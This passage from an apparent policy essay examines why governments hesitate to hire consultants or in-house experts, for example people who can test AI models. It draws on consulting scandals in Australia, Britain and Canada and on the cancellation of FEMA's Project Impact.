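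Departments do not always consider the government's internal consulting unit first. After the Deloitte affair, senators questioned Australia's employment department about both its spending on consultants and its use of the internal unit, Australian Government Consulting, according to the Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025). An internal unit makes no profits for critics to attack and can keep what it learns, but Australia's is much too small to replace consulting firms. Such units also mostly employ people who are good at strategy and organization. They can help a health ministry plan vaccination centers, but are unlikely to have a virologist or someone who has trained a frontier AI model.

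In-house consulting units are easy to close. Britain closed its Government Consulting Hub, and the next government promised to halve spending on outside consulting firms even though it had no in-house alternative.

### Why doing without expertise can look safest

Suppose a minister wants 20 people who can test AI models. If they were hired as officials at close to market salaries, they would earn more than the prime minister, a comparison that dominated British news when it involved a single adviser. Consultants would instead charge a day rate, which could also attract criticism.

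Hiring more salaried employees invites attacks on the size of the state. During Australia's 2025 election campaign, the conservative opposition promised to cut 41,000 public service jobs, after Labor had spent several years replacing outside workers with employees. Britain's government wants to use fewer consultants and also cut departments' administrative budgets by 15% by the end of the decade. Canada's governing Liberals promised to rely less on consultants, and their 2025 budget planned for about 40,000 fewer public servants than at the peak.

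A new team can attract criticism before it starts work, as South Korea's AI unit did when it failed to fill its posts. A minister who hires nobody has no salary, headcount or contract for critics to attack. The lack of expertise will become obvious only in a disaster, and by then someone else may be in charge.

This reasoning may exaggerate the danger. Macron won re-election, Canada's Liberals won in 2025 under a new leader, and Australian voters heavily defeated the party that promised to cut the public service. Healy and Malhotra's method would be hard to repeat for consultancy, because most contracts serve the whole country and researchers could not compare places that benefited with places that did not. Consulting scandals may have little effect on elections, but they can still cause weeks of trouble for the person who signed the contract, or ruin their career, and that person decides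 whether to sign the next one.

#### The case for scrutiny

Public scrutiny of consultants has been useful, even if it makes ministers cautious. PwC's leak came out because the tax office kept demanding documents, a regulator published its findings and senators released the emails. An academic caught Deloitte's invented references. Hogan's audit revealed that Canadian departments had lost track of which consultants had security clearance. These failures would be more dangerous in work on pandemics or AI-enabled attacks, where a leak could help an attacker and an invented source could mislead officials about a threat.

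Most of the rules that followed also don't prevent a government from buying expertise. A minister who can show why the work was needed, how the firm was chosen and what it delivered can answer critics much better than one who has only an invoice. The rules become harmful when each contract needs so many approvals that officials can't hire a specialist in time, or when a spending target applies equally to advice on management fashions and to skills the government lacks. A five-year ban on a large firm would also need an exception for crises, as limits on repeat business do.

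#### Whether preparedness work has been lost

There is little direct evidence that the recent cuts to consultancy have ended important preparedness work. The Australian audit could not have revealed such losses, because it sorts workers into categories such as computing, engineering and project management. For example, the health and aged care ministries and agencies spent A$432 million on external labor, including A$296 million on computing. A cut to computing could delay a system for tracking outbreaks, or it could delay only a new payroll program.

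An older American case shows that governments do cut useful preparedness programs, though it did not involve consultants. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under Project Impact, which brought officials, businesses and residents together to prepare for disasters. The Bush administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. People credited the program with limiting the earthquake's damage.

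Project Impact may have been popular. Healy and Malhotra found that between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favorable to them in participating counties than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, because those counties may have differed in other ways. But people notice a local program they take part in more easily than a contingency plan in a ministry, and voters might reward preparation more often if they could see it.

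The lack of evidence that the recent cuts did harm is only mildly reassuring, since nobody would notice that most of the lost work was missing until a disaster. A government can find out sooner whether it needs the consultants by running the same kind of exercise that tests whether they have passed on their knowledge. If officials can't manage alone, the minister will at least have a documented reason for keeping the firm.
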